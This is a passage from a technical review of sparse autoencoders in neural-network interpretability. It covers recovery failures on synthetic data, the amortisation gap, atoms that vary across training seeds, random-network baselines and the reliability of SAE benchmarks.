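With equal frequencies, the three SAEs that failed still explained about 67 per cent of the variance. That figure means little here, because even a dictionary of random atoms could explain about 90 per cent, given a good enough way of choosing atoms. This estimate comes from a rough calculation with 3,200 atoms whose directions are unrelated to the true ones. For any data point in 100 dimensions, the closest atom has a cosine similarity of about 0.34, so subtracting its contribution removes about 11 per cent of the point's squared length. Repeating this 20 times leaves about a tenth of the squared length.

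Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because its strict limit leaves less room for alternative solutions. It did better even though BatchTopK's flexible limit seems to match the data more closely. The number of active variables varied, typically between 16 and 24, so TopK's fixed limit of 20 was wrong for most points. TopK's advantage may be specific to this kind of data, since it disappeared when they moved to a language model.

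In the long-tailed version, all four SAEs found mainly the most common variables. Finding these reduces reconstruction error the most, as the previous section's calculation for rare variables showed. At these frequencies, the most common 43 per cent of variables account for about 99 per cent of all the times that any variable is active, so finding more than TopK's 43 per cent would do little to reduce the error. The most common 8 per cent account for only about 55 per cent of activity, so the other SAEs also missed many variables that mattered for reconstruction.

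All these variables were independent. SynthSAEBench, a benchmark that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso published in 2026, adds structured correlations. Korznikov and colleagues ran the same four SAEs on it and averaged the cosine similarity between each true direction and its closest atom. With k = 20, TopK scored 0.64 and the other three scored between 0.31 and 0.44. With k = 100, TopK rose to 0.83 and the others to between 0.38 and 0.50. Explained variance stayed between 0.77 and 0.95, so it again gave little indication that the SAEs had recovered the true directions poorly.

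### Accurate reconstruction from dense codes

*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) reports a different failure. The experiment tested when an SAE recovers nested variables and when it merges them, as in the labrador example. It followed a protocol from Lionel Levine's research agenda that fixed the data, training procedure and definitions of success in advance.

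The data had 256 random directions in 64 dimensions. Each ordinary variable was active on one data point in 32, with a strength between 1 and 2. The variables were arranged in 128 pairs, and a chosen share of the pairs were nested, so that one member could be active only when the other was. The SAEs used ReLU and an L1 penalty. An SAE counted as successful if every true direction had its own atom with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. An atom counted as merged if it lay very close to a weighted sum of two true directions but not to either of them.

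Plascencia trained 200 SAEs under ten combinations of settings, with 20 random starts for each. None recovered the full dictionary, and none contained a merged atom. Only 215 of the 51,200 possible matches between a variable and an atom occurred. Reconstruction was nevertheless almost perfect, with an average error of at most about 0.1 per cent of the data's squared length. These are the results when half the pairs were nested:

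| Penalty weight λ | Atoms | Median similarity of a true direction to its closest atom | Share of atoms active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 256 | 0.47 | 31% |
| 0.001 | 256 | 0.57 | 30% |
| 0.003 | 256 | 0.73 | 45% |
| 0.01 | 256 | 0.58 | 48% |
| 0.001 | 512 | 0.71 | 23% |

Random atoms would score about 0.34 in the third column, so training moved the atoms towards the true directions but stopped well short of them. Only 2.4 per cent of the true variables were active at a time, while the share of active atoms was 10 to 28 times that across all ten settings. Atoms were counted as active if their coefficient was above 0.00000001, so some of the extra atoms may have contributed almost nothing.

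It is easy to build a dense code that reconstructs the data perfectly without recovering any of the true variables. One such code uses 64 axes at right angles, with two atoms per axis, one for each direction. The encoder computes a point's position along every axis, and ReLU keeps whichever atom of each pair has the positive value. This reconstructs every point exactly with 128 atoms, half of them active at a time. The SAEs' actual atoms were less regular, but with nearly half of them active, the SAEs' codes were closer to this solution than to the true one.

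Plascencia doubled the number of training steps for the best setting with 256 atoms, but the median similarity rose only from 0.727 to 0.729. The protocol computes each step from the whole dataset, which is unusual, so Plascencia also tried the standard method of using a small random batch for each step. With that method, the median similarity reached 0.739 and then stopped improving.

The standard method was about 64 times faster, so it was practical to train another 3,300 SAEs, covering all 165 combinations of settings in the protocol. Again there were no full recoveries and no merged atoms. A third of these SAEs had only 128 atoms, so they could not have recovered all 256 variables, which leaves 2,200 informative runs. In the best setting, an average of 4.6 per cent of the variables had a matching atom.

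Changing the share of nested pairs made little difference. But nesting also made the dependent variable 32 times rarer, so the experiment can't separate the effect of nesting from the effect of rarity. All the runs shared a single set of true directions. The results are strong evidence about this type of SAE on this dataset, but much weaker evidence about TopK SAEs or other data.

### New combinations of familiar variables

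A user of an SAE would also want correct codes for combinations of variables missing from the training data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this with three variables in two dimensions. The training data contained variables 1 and 2 together, and 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. In the test, the SAE gave the missing pair codes that belonged to the training pairs. Adding a hidden layer of 256 units to the encoder made the codes almost perfect for the familiar pairs but left them completely wrong for the new one.

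The larger experiments had 50 to 10,000 variables, usually with ten active. During training, variable 1 appeared only with variables from the first half of the list, and in the test of new combinations it appeared only with variables from the second half. For each method, the researchers matched coefficients to true variables one to one and measured the average correlation, where 1 means perfect recovery.

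They then swapped parts between methods to find which part caused the problem. The solver in the table below is a classical one that takes at least 100 steps per input.

| Dictionary | Source of the codes | Correlation with the true variables |
|---|---|---|
| True | Solver | At least 0.95 on familiar combinations |
| Learned in alternation with the solver | Solver | About 0.75 to 0.95, falling to 0.3 with 10,000 variables |
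| Learned by an SAE | SAE's encoder | About 0.15 to 0.4 |
| Learned by an SAE | Solver | About 0.15 to 0.4 |

When the solver used the true dictionary, a simple classifier could also tell from its codes whether variable 1 was above half strength in about 97 per cent of the new combinations. Replacing an SAE's encoder with the solver barely helped, so the main fault was in the SAE's dictionary, whose atoms had the right lengths but the wrong directions. Varying the solver's sparsity penalty over three orders of magnitude brought only modest gains.

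TopK was an exception in small problems, where its encoder was a greater weakness than its dictionary. With 100 variables, its atoms had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 to the true directions, but only about half the atoms that its encoder activated were correct. When the solver started from this dictionary, the correlation was already 0.87 on new combinations. In a separate test of the same size, TopK's own codes reached a correlation of only about 0.35 to 0.45, even on familiar combinations.

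More data helped the classical method much more than the SAEs. With 100 variables in 47 dimensions, increasing the training set from 100 points to 1,000 raised the classical method's correlation from about 0.5 to 0.98. ReLU and TopK SAEs levelled off at 0.35 to 0.45 even with 100,000 points, and JumpReLU got worse.

Neither SAEs nor the classical method found the right directions with thousands of variables, but this may only be because there was too little data. Those tests used 5,000 training points, so with 5,000 variables and ten active at a time, each variable appeared in only about ten points. Gribonval and Schnass's formula, m log m, gives a requirement of roughly 43,000 points, ignoring constants.

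Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that dictionary learning is the bottleneck, whereas in Nelson and colleagues' tests a better encoder was the deciding factor. The two findings are compatible because an SAE adjusts its atoms to the codes its encoder supplies, so a poor encoder can produce a poor dictionary. Replacing the encoder after training is then too late to improve the dictionary, but Nelson and colleagues used their better encoder during training.

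### A solution that training cannot leave

Training can also stop at a wrong dictionary even when the correct one has a lower error. Tang and colleagues construct a case small enough to check by hand. Two variables have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and never occur together. The SAE has two atoms and can activate only one at a time, so a perfect solution exists.

Suppose the encoder for atom 1 adds the two coordinates, atom 1 is (0.5, 0.5), and atom 2 is (0, 0). (The example doesn't require atoms to have length 1.) For the input (1, 0), the encoder returns a coefficient of 1 for atom 1, so the SAE outputs (0.5, 0.5). The squared error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The input (0, 1) gives the same output and the same error, so the total loss is 1, compared with 0 for the correct dictionary.

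Training changes the encoder and the dictionary in small steps, and here no such step helps:

- With the encoder fixed, the best choice for atom 1 is the average of the two inputs, which it already is.
- With the dictionary fixed, a coefficient of a gives an error of (1 − a/2)² + (a/2)² on either input. This is smallest at a = 1, the value that the encoder already returns.
- Atom 2 is never active, so changing it slightly has no effect on the error, and training has no reason to move it.

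Changing the encoder and atom 1 together doesn't help either. A single atom can represent only one line, so the lowest possible total error for these two inputs is 1. Moving atom 1 to (1, 0) would lose the second variable completely and still give a loss of 1. The loss can fall below 1 only if the SAE also uses atom 2.

Tang and colleagues prove that there are many solutions with a positive loss from which neither the encoder nor the dictionary can improve while the other stays fixed. Such a solution exists for every division of the variables among the atoms that an encoder can produce, provided at least one atom responds to several variables. The theorem doesn't establish how often training ends at one of these solutions.

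The usual remedy for inactive atoms is to reset them during training and point them towards inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly. In an SAE with 131,072 atoms trained on Llama 3.1 8B, resetting lowered the final loss, but this doesn't prove that the reset atoms matched true variables. Inactive atoms also can't explain every failure. Plascencia's SAEs had far too many active atoms, and none of them had merged two variables.

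### The amortisation gap

In statistics, amortised inference means learning one function that estimates the hidden quantities for every input, instead of solving a new problem each time. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) defines an SAE as an amortised approximation to sparse coding, in which the encoder's design limits the codes it can return. The amortisation gap is the difference between those codes and the best possible ones.

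*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill and Klindt, 2024) proves that this gap can't be zero for a single-layer encoder if there are more variables than dimensions and at least two variables can be active together. The proof compares the encoder's outputs for single variables with its outputs for pairs.

Suppose the encoder returns perfect codes. When only variable 1 is active, atom 1's raw value, before ReLU, must equal the variable's strength. When variable 2 is also active, that value must stay the same. But the raw values are linear, so variable 2 adds a contribution to atom 1's value, and that contribution must be zero. The same holds for every other pair, so each variable must affect only its own atom's raw value.

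The raw values for each variable alone form the rows of a table. If the codes were perfect, every entry would be zero except on the diagonal, so with N variables the rows would point in N independent directions. But the encoder computes the rows linearly from activations with only M dimensions, so they can point in at most M independent directions. Since N is larger than M, perfect codes are impossible. The same reasoning applies to TopK and JumpReLU, which don't change the values they keep.

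The theorem doesn't determine how large the gap is, because even a tiny error counts. To measure it, O'Neill and Klindt used 16 variables in 8 dimensions, with three active at a time. They first trained encoders directly on the true codes, so there was no dictionary to learn. Codes from an encoder with a hidden layer of 1,024 units had a correlation with the true codes about 0.1 higher than codes from the SAE's encoder. When they supplied the true dictionary but not the codes, optimising each code separately worked best. When the methods had to learn both, classical sparse coding produced codes more than 10 per cent better than the SAE's and atoms about 10 per cent better.

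The gap could also explain Plascencia's dense codes, a question Plascencia leaves open. In the data without nesting, an average of eight variables are active and their strengths add up to about 12. At λ = 0.01, the strongest penalty in the protocol, the true code has a penalty of 0.12 and no reconstruction error. The code that uses two atoms for each of 64 axes has an L1 norm of about 27 and a penalty of 0.27. The true dictionary would therefore have a lower loss if a solver computed the codes.

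An encoder that measures each variable with a single dot product also picks up interference from the other seven. Random directions in 64 dimensions typically have an overlap of about 1/8, so each measurement is off by about 0.5. Even if the encoder activates exactly the right eight atoms, these errors add about 1.0 to the objective, which counts half the squared error. This brings the total for the true dictionary to about 1.1, well above the dense code's 0.27. By this estimate, λ would have to be about seven times larger for the two totals to be equal. The calculation is rough, and a better one-layer encoder would reduce the difference, but it suggests that the dense solution may be close to what this objective rewards, rather than a result of training getting stuck.

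Sun, Wang and Hu (2026), in *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, blame amortisation for several other faults, including absorption, splitting and atoms that are never active. They found that these faults generally got worse as codes became sparser, and were considerably milder when the SAE relied less on a shared encoder. However, better codes can't completely cure absorption, because in the labrador example the L1 penalty favoured the wrong dictionary even though both dictionaries had the best possible codes.

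A more powerful encoder might also find variables that the network itself can't access, as Bricken and colleagues feared. O'Neill and Klindt looked for signs of this in GPT-2 small. An encoder with a hidden layer reconstructed activations slightly better than an ordinary SAE with about the same L0, and automatic descriptions of its atoms were about equally accurate. This is some evidence that the atoms are no harder to interpret, but the test didn't check whether GPT-2 used the variables.

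### Choosing one atom at a time

Costa and colleagues tried matching pursuit on handwritten digits. This encoder lies between a one-pass encoder and a full solver. At each step, it selects the atom whose dot product with the remainder of the input is largest, and uses that dot product as the coefficient. Costa and colleagues trained the dictionary through these steps, so the atoms adapt to this selection rule.

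Suppose two atoms have a cosine similarity of 0.6, and an input contains 2 units of the first and 1 of the second. The methods return these coefficients:

| Method | Atom 1 | Atom 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One pass of dot products | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Matching pursuit | 2.6 | 0.64 |
| Solver, with a negligible penalty | 2 | 1 |

The one-pass encoder double-counts the part that the atoms share. Matching pursuit avoids this by removing the first atom's contribution before it measures the second, but it assigns the whole shared part to the first atom and leaves too little for the second. The solver can keep adjusting both coefficients until they are correct.

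Barin-Pacela and colleagues also point out that matching pursuit never drops an atom once it has chosen it, so an early mistake affects every later choice. But the order of the choices, from broad atoms to specific ones, can be informative when variables are nested. Matching pursuit also needs only one step for each active atom, compared with 100 to 300 for the solver, although the steps have to run one after another.

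### Impossible, or not found by this training

The dimension-counting rules from the earlier section on guarantees help explain why some of these tests went better than others. The rules give k ln(m/k) dimensions for a solver and (k²/ln k) × ln(m/k) for linear reading. The table also includes Tang and colleagues' benchmark.

| Variables and average number active | Actual dimensions | Solver rule | Linear rule | Result |
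|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, with 10 active (Tang's benchmark) | 768 | 46 | 200 | TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs recovered about 85%; ReLU and JumpReLU none |
| 16, with 3 active | 8 | 5 | 14 | Sparse coding beat the SAE |
| 100, with 10 active | 47 | 23 | 100 | The classical method succeeded; SAE codes were poor |
| 256, with 8 active | 64 | 28 | 107 | ReLU SAEs failed |
| 3,200, with 20 active | 100 | 101 | 678 | TopK recovered the directions; three other SAEs failed |

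Tang's benchmark is the only one with enough dimensions to read the variables linearly, and the only one in which BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs did well. Both failed with 3,200 variables in 100 dimensions. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs failed even on Tang's benchmark, so having enough dimensions doesn't make up for codes that are far too dense.

Both rules omit a constant, so we can't tell whether recovery is possible when a rule requires 101 dimensions and the data has 100. Barin-Pacela and colleagues measured a constant of about 2 for one solver on problems with 50 to 200 variables. If the constant were the same for these datasets, Korznikov's data would need about 203 dimensions but had 100, and Plascencia's would need about 55 and had 64.

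TopK's success on Korznikov's data doesn't contradict this, because the rule is about codes and the test scored only directions. Interference changes from one input to the next and largely averages out over many inputs, so training can give atoms the right directions while many individual codes are still wrong. TopK's result proves that the data contained enough information to find the directions, so a lack of information doesn't explain why the other three SAEs failed.

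There is no such direct proof for Plascencia's data. Any 64 random directions in 64 dimensions are almost certainly independent, so the spark condition holds for up to 32 active variables, and only about eight were active on average. The correct code is therefore unique in principle, given the true dictionary and no noise. Hillar and Sommer's theorem implies that the dictionary could be identified too if the data covered enough combinations. It is unknown whether a practical method can identify the dictionary from 262,144 training points. Plascencia explicitly does not claim that recovery is impossible, and lists a comparison with exact sparse coding as a next step.

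## Good scores without the right variables

Researchers can check an SAE's dictionary against the true latent variables in artificial data, but they don't know what those variables are in a real network. They therefore score SAEs on tasks that a correct dictionary should do well on. A high score is good evidence of recovery only if wrong dictionaries score badly, and several recent tests suggest that they often don't.

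### Four substitutes for an answer key

Explained variance measures how closely an SAE rebuilds the activations. A related test puts the rebuilt activations back into the network and measures how much worse the network becomes at predicting the next word.

Automatic interpretation tests whether a short description can predict when an atom is active. In the version that Korznikov and colleagues used, a language model reads up to 15 passages that strongly activate an atom and writes a description such as "sentiment terms". A second model receives this description and 100 passages, and has to identify the 50 that activate the atom. Guessing would score 0.5.

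Sparse probing measures whether one or a few atoms can identify a labelled concept, such as a positive review. Researchers pick the atom whose average coefficient differs most between texts with and without the concept, then train a simple classifier on that atom alone. A classifier that guesses at random would score 0.5.

Causal editing tests whether changing some coefficients changes one fact without changing others. RAVEL, the usual test, first learns which coefficients to replace, then replaces their values for "Paris" with their values for "Tokyo". A successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. The score averages success at changing the first fact and at preserving the second, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5.

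### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three versions that could learn less:

- With a frozen decoder, the atoms are random directions that never change, but the encoder learns.
- With a frozen encoder, the encoder's directions are random and never change. Only the activation thresholds and the atoms learn.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, the atoms start at random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting direction.

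The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 atoms and an average of 160 active.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one atom | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues' summary compares full training with the best baseline for each metric. It reports that the baselines match full training, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. The interpretability and editing scores come from the soft-frozen decoder, and the probing score comes from the frozen decoder. No single baseline came this close on all three. In 30 comparisons across two models, full training gave significantly higher explained variance every time, better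 probing 21 times and better editing 20 times.

The soft-frozen atoms are also only partly random. A minimum cosine similarity of 0.8 lets each atom turn up to 37 degrees from its random start. The atom can then consist of 0.8 times that start plus 0.6 times a learned direction, which gives it a similarity of about 0.6 to almost any true variable. The best of 73,728 purely random atoms would reach only about 0.1. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a true direction has almost no chance of lying within the permitted range of any atom, but this rules out only close matches. Their stricter test, which raised the minimum similarity to 0.95 and so capped the learned part at 0.31, is more convincing. Explained variance fell to 0.69, but the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68.

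Interpretability and probing scores depend on when atoms are active, which the encoder determines. Two of the baselines still train the encoder, so the frozen encoder is the stricter control for these metrics. It did worse, with only about 30 per cent of its atoms scoring above 0.7 for interpretability and a probing score of 0.64, which is still well above chance. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of atoms, some will correlate with almost any concept by accident.

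On Llama-3-8B, with 131,072 atoms, the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.75 for probing and 0.52 for editing, compared with 0.77 and 0.53 for full training. The editing scores mean little here, because one JumpReLU SAE with a frozen decoder scored 0.49 for editing even though it failed completely, with an explained variance of zero and probing at chance. A fully trained JumpReLU SAE scored only 0.53, slightly more than an edit that does nothing.

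### Readable atoms from untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the network instead of the SAE. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Some copies kept the trained token vectors, while others had random ones. As a further control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise at every token, so a repeated word got a different vector each time.

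The trained and random versions of the largest model had overlapping interpretability scores across layers, while the noise control scored close to chance. The gap in scores between trained and random versions was wider in small models. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, who could use such scores to tell a trained one-layer model from a random one.

An untrained network can produce readable atoms because of patterns in the text itself. A random network gives a rare word such as "serendipitous" the same starting vector each time it appears, then applies the same random weights, so its occurrences tend to produce similar activations. An SAE can assign an atom to these activations, and "the word serendipitous" would be an accurate description of that atom.

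If a single layer only multiplies its input by a random table R, it keeps the input's sparse code. An input Dz, where z is the sparse code and D is a table of directions, becomes (RD)z, which has different directions but the same z. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found that random networks with non-linear layers might even make their inputs look sparser. They leave open how much of the effect comes from the text and how much from the network.

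These atoms capture a real variable, the identity of a word, which is present in the random network's activations, but they can't be evidence of anything the network learned. Heap and colleagues did find a difference in how many different tokens activated each atom. In the trained models, atoms in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract variables, while in the random models they mostly continued to respond to one token or a few. SAEs may therefore still find more in trained networks, and the researchers claim only that it doesn't show up in the average interpretability score.

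### Different atoms from the same data

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They matched the atoms of the two SAEs one to one, first by encoder direction and then by decoder direction, and counted an atom as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The SAEs shared 30 per cent of their 131,000 atoms on Llama 3 8B and 42 per cent of their 32,768 atoms on Pythia 160M.

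Many unshared atoms were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.87, although the atom matched to it in the other SAE had almost nothing in common with it. Each run might therefore be finding a different subset of a large set of true variables.

Further runs make a simple version of this idea unlikely. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia and found that about 35 per cent of atoms appeared in only one. If every atom had the same 42 per cent chance of reappearing in another run, only about 1 per cent would be missing from all eight others. The atoms found in only one SAE must come from a very large pool, which could be a long tail of rare variables or a set of arbitrary directions.

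In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied this with 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 atoms. They used a looser rule that compares only decoder directions. About 52 per cent of atoms were "stable", meaning they reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent were "unstable", meaning they reappeared in at most 5 per cent. The unstable atoms were active less often, and their descriptions were more likely to mention word fragments. Turning off stable atoms damaged reconstruction and next-word prediction far more than turning off four times as many unstable ones.

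The unstable atoms rarely reappeared individually, but together they spanned much the same subspace in every run, so they were not pure noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with 100 artificial variables in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the variables sharing a single plane. The SAEs found the other 80 almost every time, but the atoms for the shared plane had only about a 25 per cent chance of reappearing. This supports the earlier suggestion that two runs can divide the same curve or plane differently, but it doesn't prove that every unstable atom in GPT-2 arises this way.

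### More data and more stable methods

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the differences disappear with enough data, comparing SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. The table shows how many atoms in SAEs on Gemma-2-2B had a match in the reference under Paulo and Belrose's strict rule.

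| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

Reconstruction was already close to the reference at the smaller sizes, and several other benchmark scores changed little or irregularly. Someone who watched only those scores could stop training long before the atoms stopped changing.

The experiment doesn't establish how well two SAEs would agree if both had been trained on the full 500 million tokens. The two runs may have started from the same random weights, because two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print have the same position in both dictionaries. A shared start would inflate the agreement. Korznikov and colleagues found that one SAE had reached most of its final explained variance after 5 per cent of training, while most of its atoms were still close to their random starting directions.

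When Gerasimov and colleagues trained for much longer, the share of unstable atoms fell at first but levelled off at about 8 per cent by 10 billion tokens. This plateau is consistent with Ghosh and colleagues' theorem, because its guarantee that two dictionaries will converge with more data holds only if the objective has a single best dictionary and training reaches it.

Several remedies therefore change the method:

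- Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, replace the encoder with a solver throughout training, correct the shrinkage of the coefficients, and penalise very similar atoms that are active together. Across four vision and language settings, dictionaries agreed 17.6 per cent better between runs than the average of six SAE methods, and codes agreed 35.9 per cent better.
- *Aligned Training* (2026) ties each atom's encoder direction to its decoder direction. This improved agreement between dictionaries of 65,000 atoms on Gemma 2 2B.
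- *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) regularises the SAE's weights, and uses Paulo and Belrose's strict rule to judge the result.
- Gerasimov and colleagues pool the atoms of several SAEs, remove near-duplicates, and start a new SAE from the ones most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE.

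Choi and colleagues are right to measure codes separately. Nelson and colleagues point out that codes can differ between runs even when the dictionaries are fairly stable.

Agreement between runs can also be a guide to recovery, but it doesn't guarantee it. In Choi and colleagues' tests on artificial data, methods that agreed better across runs also recovered the truth better, with a correlation of 0.90 for dictionaries and 0.99 for codes, but those data were sparse sums of independent variables. In the labrador example, an L1 penalty favours the same wrong dictionary in every run. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty were the most stable type in Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, with under 1 per cent of atoms unstable, yet ReLU SAEs recovered none of the variables in Tang and colleagues' benchmark.

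### An audit of the benchmarks

SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs, includes automatic interpretation, sparse probing and RAVEL. It also has two tests that turn atoms off. Spurious correlation removal starts with a deliberately biased classifier, for example one trained only on male doctors, and measures how much of the bias disappears when the gender atoms are off. Targeted probe perturbation turns off the atoms for one class, such as a profession, and checks whether this harms that class's classifier more than the classifiers for other classes.

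In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) first ran each test five times on one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, changing only the test's random seed. Chanin used the spread of scores to calculate how far apart two single scores must be for the difference to be reliable.

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, one atom | 0.763 | 0.004 |
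| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automatic interpretation | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, one atom | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 atoms | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 atoms | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Korznikov and colleagues used the sparse probing test with five types of concept. They found a gap of 0.03 between full training and the frozen decoder, which is smaller than the 0.035 in the table, so a single run of each could not have shown which was better. The version of the test with 113 datasets, which was developed from a comparison between SAEs and supervised probes, is much more precise.

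A precise test can still fail to measure whether an SAE has recovered the true variables, so Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial data with known variables and compared their test scores with how well their atoms matched the true directions. Sparse probing scores tracked the match reasonably well, with rank correlations of about 0.5 to 0.9 when the SAE was large enough to cover at least some of the variables. But the scores levelled off too early to distinguish between good SAEs. With 16 atoms per classifier, nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99 on single variables, although their average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

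At its usual setting, targeted probe perturbation had almost no correlation with the match. On spurious correlation removal, a perfect SAE built from the true variables ranked below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. The soft-frozen baseline did best on automatic interpretation and RAVEL, which Chanin could not check against known variables because the first needs real text and the second needs a real language model.

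In the last part of the audit, Chanin checked whether the tests can distinguish one SAE from another. When spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation turned off 500 atoms, scores fell as training went on, as if training made the SAEs worse. Chanin also compared four variants of the Matryoshka SAE, with three training runs of each. On only seven of 34 measures were the differences between variants larger than the random variation between runs. Four of those seven measured reconstruction, and the others were RAVEL and two settings of the larger probing test. If a researcher trains each variant once and picks the one with the highest score, the choice may depend mostly on the random seed.

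### Weak metrics or artificial atoms?

A high score for a random baseline is evidence against the metric. It doesn't prove that the atoms of a fully trained SAE are wrong, because a poor metric can give the same score to correct and incorrect atoms. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluation, not a verdict on SAEs.

Differences between runs are more direct evidence that the dictionaries are incomplete or wrong. But many atoms do depend on what the network has learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, far fewer of the atoms were stable, though automatic descriptions could still score highly.

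Both explanations therefore seem right, but for different atoms. In trained networks, a core of atoms reappears in nearly every run and accounts for most of the reconstruction. Other atoms depend on the seed, though some of them have convincing descriptions. The usual scores don't reliably separate the two groups, and a dictionary's average score is even less informative about any one atom.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes handling this uncertainty by treating an explanation of a network as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions about the network the explanation must answer, which kinds of explanation they allow and how they measure error. They would then report the uncertainty and, if several explanations fit equally well, publish all of them instead of picking one. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead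 salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for the number of them, so it found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions.

A report on an SAE atom could include how often it reappears across seeds and how its score compares with scores from randomised networks. The second check needn't take much computation, since twenty randomised versions are enough for a test at the usual 5 per cent level, and some, such as random rotations of the activations, need no new training of the network. However, each comparison tests only one thing. For example, comparison with a network with random weights can show whether a result depends on training, but not whether the SAE found the right directions.

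The paper disputes the objection that better methods will fix these problems without a new statistical framework. It argues that many of the fixes so far, such as random baselines and cross-validation, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced case by case. It also argues that people who believe a network has one true set of variables need statistical rigor too, since they have to show that the evidence supports only their set.

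Repeating an analysis won't expose every error, though. If the objective favours a wrong dictionary, every run would return it, so its error bars would be tiny. The paper counts a mismatch between what researchers measure and what they claim as a separate kind of failure. Its framework lets researchers include interventions, like the one that exposed absorption in Gemma, among the questions they ask.

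## Does failure on data imply failure on trained networks?

A pessimist might extend the failures on photographs and text to trained networks as follows:

1. Sparse dictionary learning misses most of the meaningful variables in images and text.
2. A network trained end to end learns from the same images and text.
3. The network's internal variables will therefore not be sparse, separate directions, and dictionary learning will miss them too.

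The first step holds for pixels but only partly for text, where the method found some topics and word senses. The second step is true but leaves out what the network does with the data. Each layer applies non-linear operations, and training favors any change to the data's form that helps with the task. Most failures on pixels came from the way pixels combine, so they are poor evidence about variables that a network has already recomputed.

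The earlier images of ten shapes in a hundred tiles needed 1,000 atoms as pixels, one for each image. Suppose a network has a detector for each image, and a later layer adds up the hundred cross detectors to get one number for "cross", does the same for the other shapes, and adds up the ten detectors for each tile. That layer's activation is a shape direction plus a position direction, so 110 atoms can rebuild it exactly with two active at a time. The method could still fail, because in a dictionary with room for 1,000 atoms, the L1 penalty would again favour combined atoms such as "cross in tile 17".

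So the third step doesn't follow, but some failures do carry over, because a network cannot change which things occur together in the world.

| Cause of failure | Can a network remove it? | Findings in trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, lighting and movement | Yes, by recomputing the image in other terms | Atoms for objects and parts in DINOv2 |
| Variables that contain one another | No, every labrador is still a dog | Absorption of first letters in Gemma 2 2B |
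| Variables that form a cycle | No, a circle still needs two dimensions | Circles for weekdays and months |
| Rare variables | Partly, by representing them more strongly | Atoms that change between training runs are active less often |

Superposition adds a difficulty that the data didn't have.

### When a classifier undoes the tangling

*From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) states the optimistic reply mathematically. In its model, variables z, such as "elephant" and "pink ball", produce an image x through an unknown function g. A network then turns the image into an activation y through a function f. Both functions are non-linear. In the case of g, for example, adding the pixels of an elephant picture to those of a ball picture gives a blurry mixture rather than a picture of both. But f may cancel the non-linearity of g, so that y = Φz for some fixed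 table Φ. The activations would then be sums of directions, as dictionary learning assumes.

Their main support is a theorem about classifiers by Reizinger and colleagues. Suppose each unit of a variable z₁ raises the log-odds of "dog" over "cat" (the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities) by 2. The network's last step computes these log-odds as a weighted sum of activations. If the network predicts as well as possible, its log-odds match the true ones on every image, so the weighted sum equals 2z₁ plus a constant. Other pairs of classes give other combinations of variables, and with enough varied classes, every variable is a weighted sum of activations.

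That still leaves the variables mixed together, because Φ can be any invertible matrix. Klindt and colleagues therefore add sparse coding as a second step to separate the variables, relying on the classical theorems. Since nobody knows the true variables of a real network, they propose interpretability scores as a substitute check, assuming that a mixture of variables is always harder to interpret than a single one.

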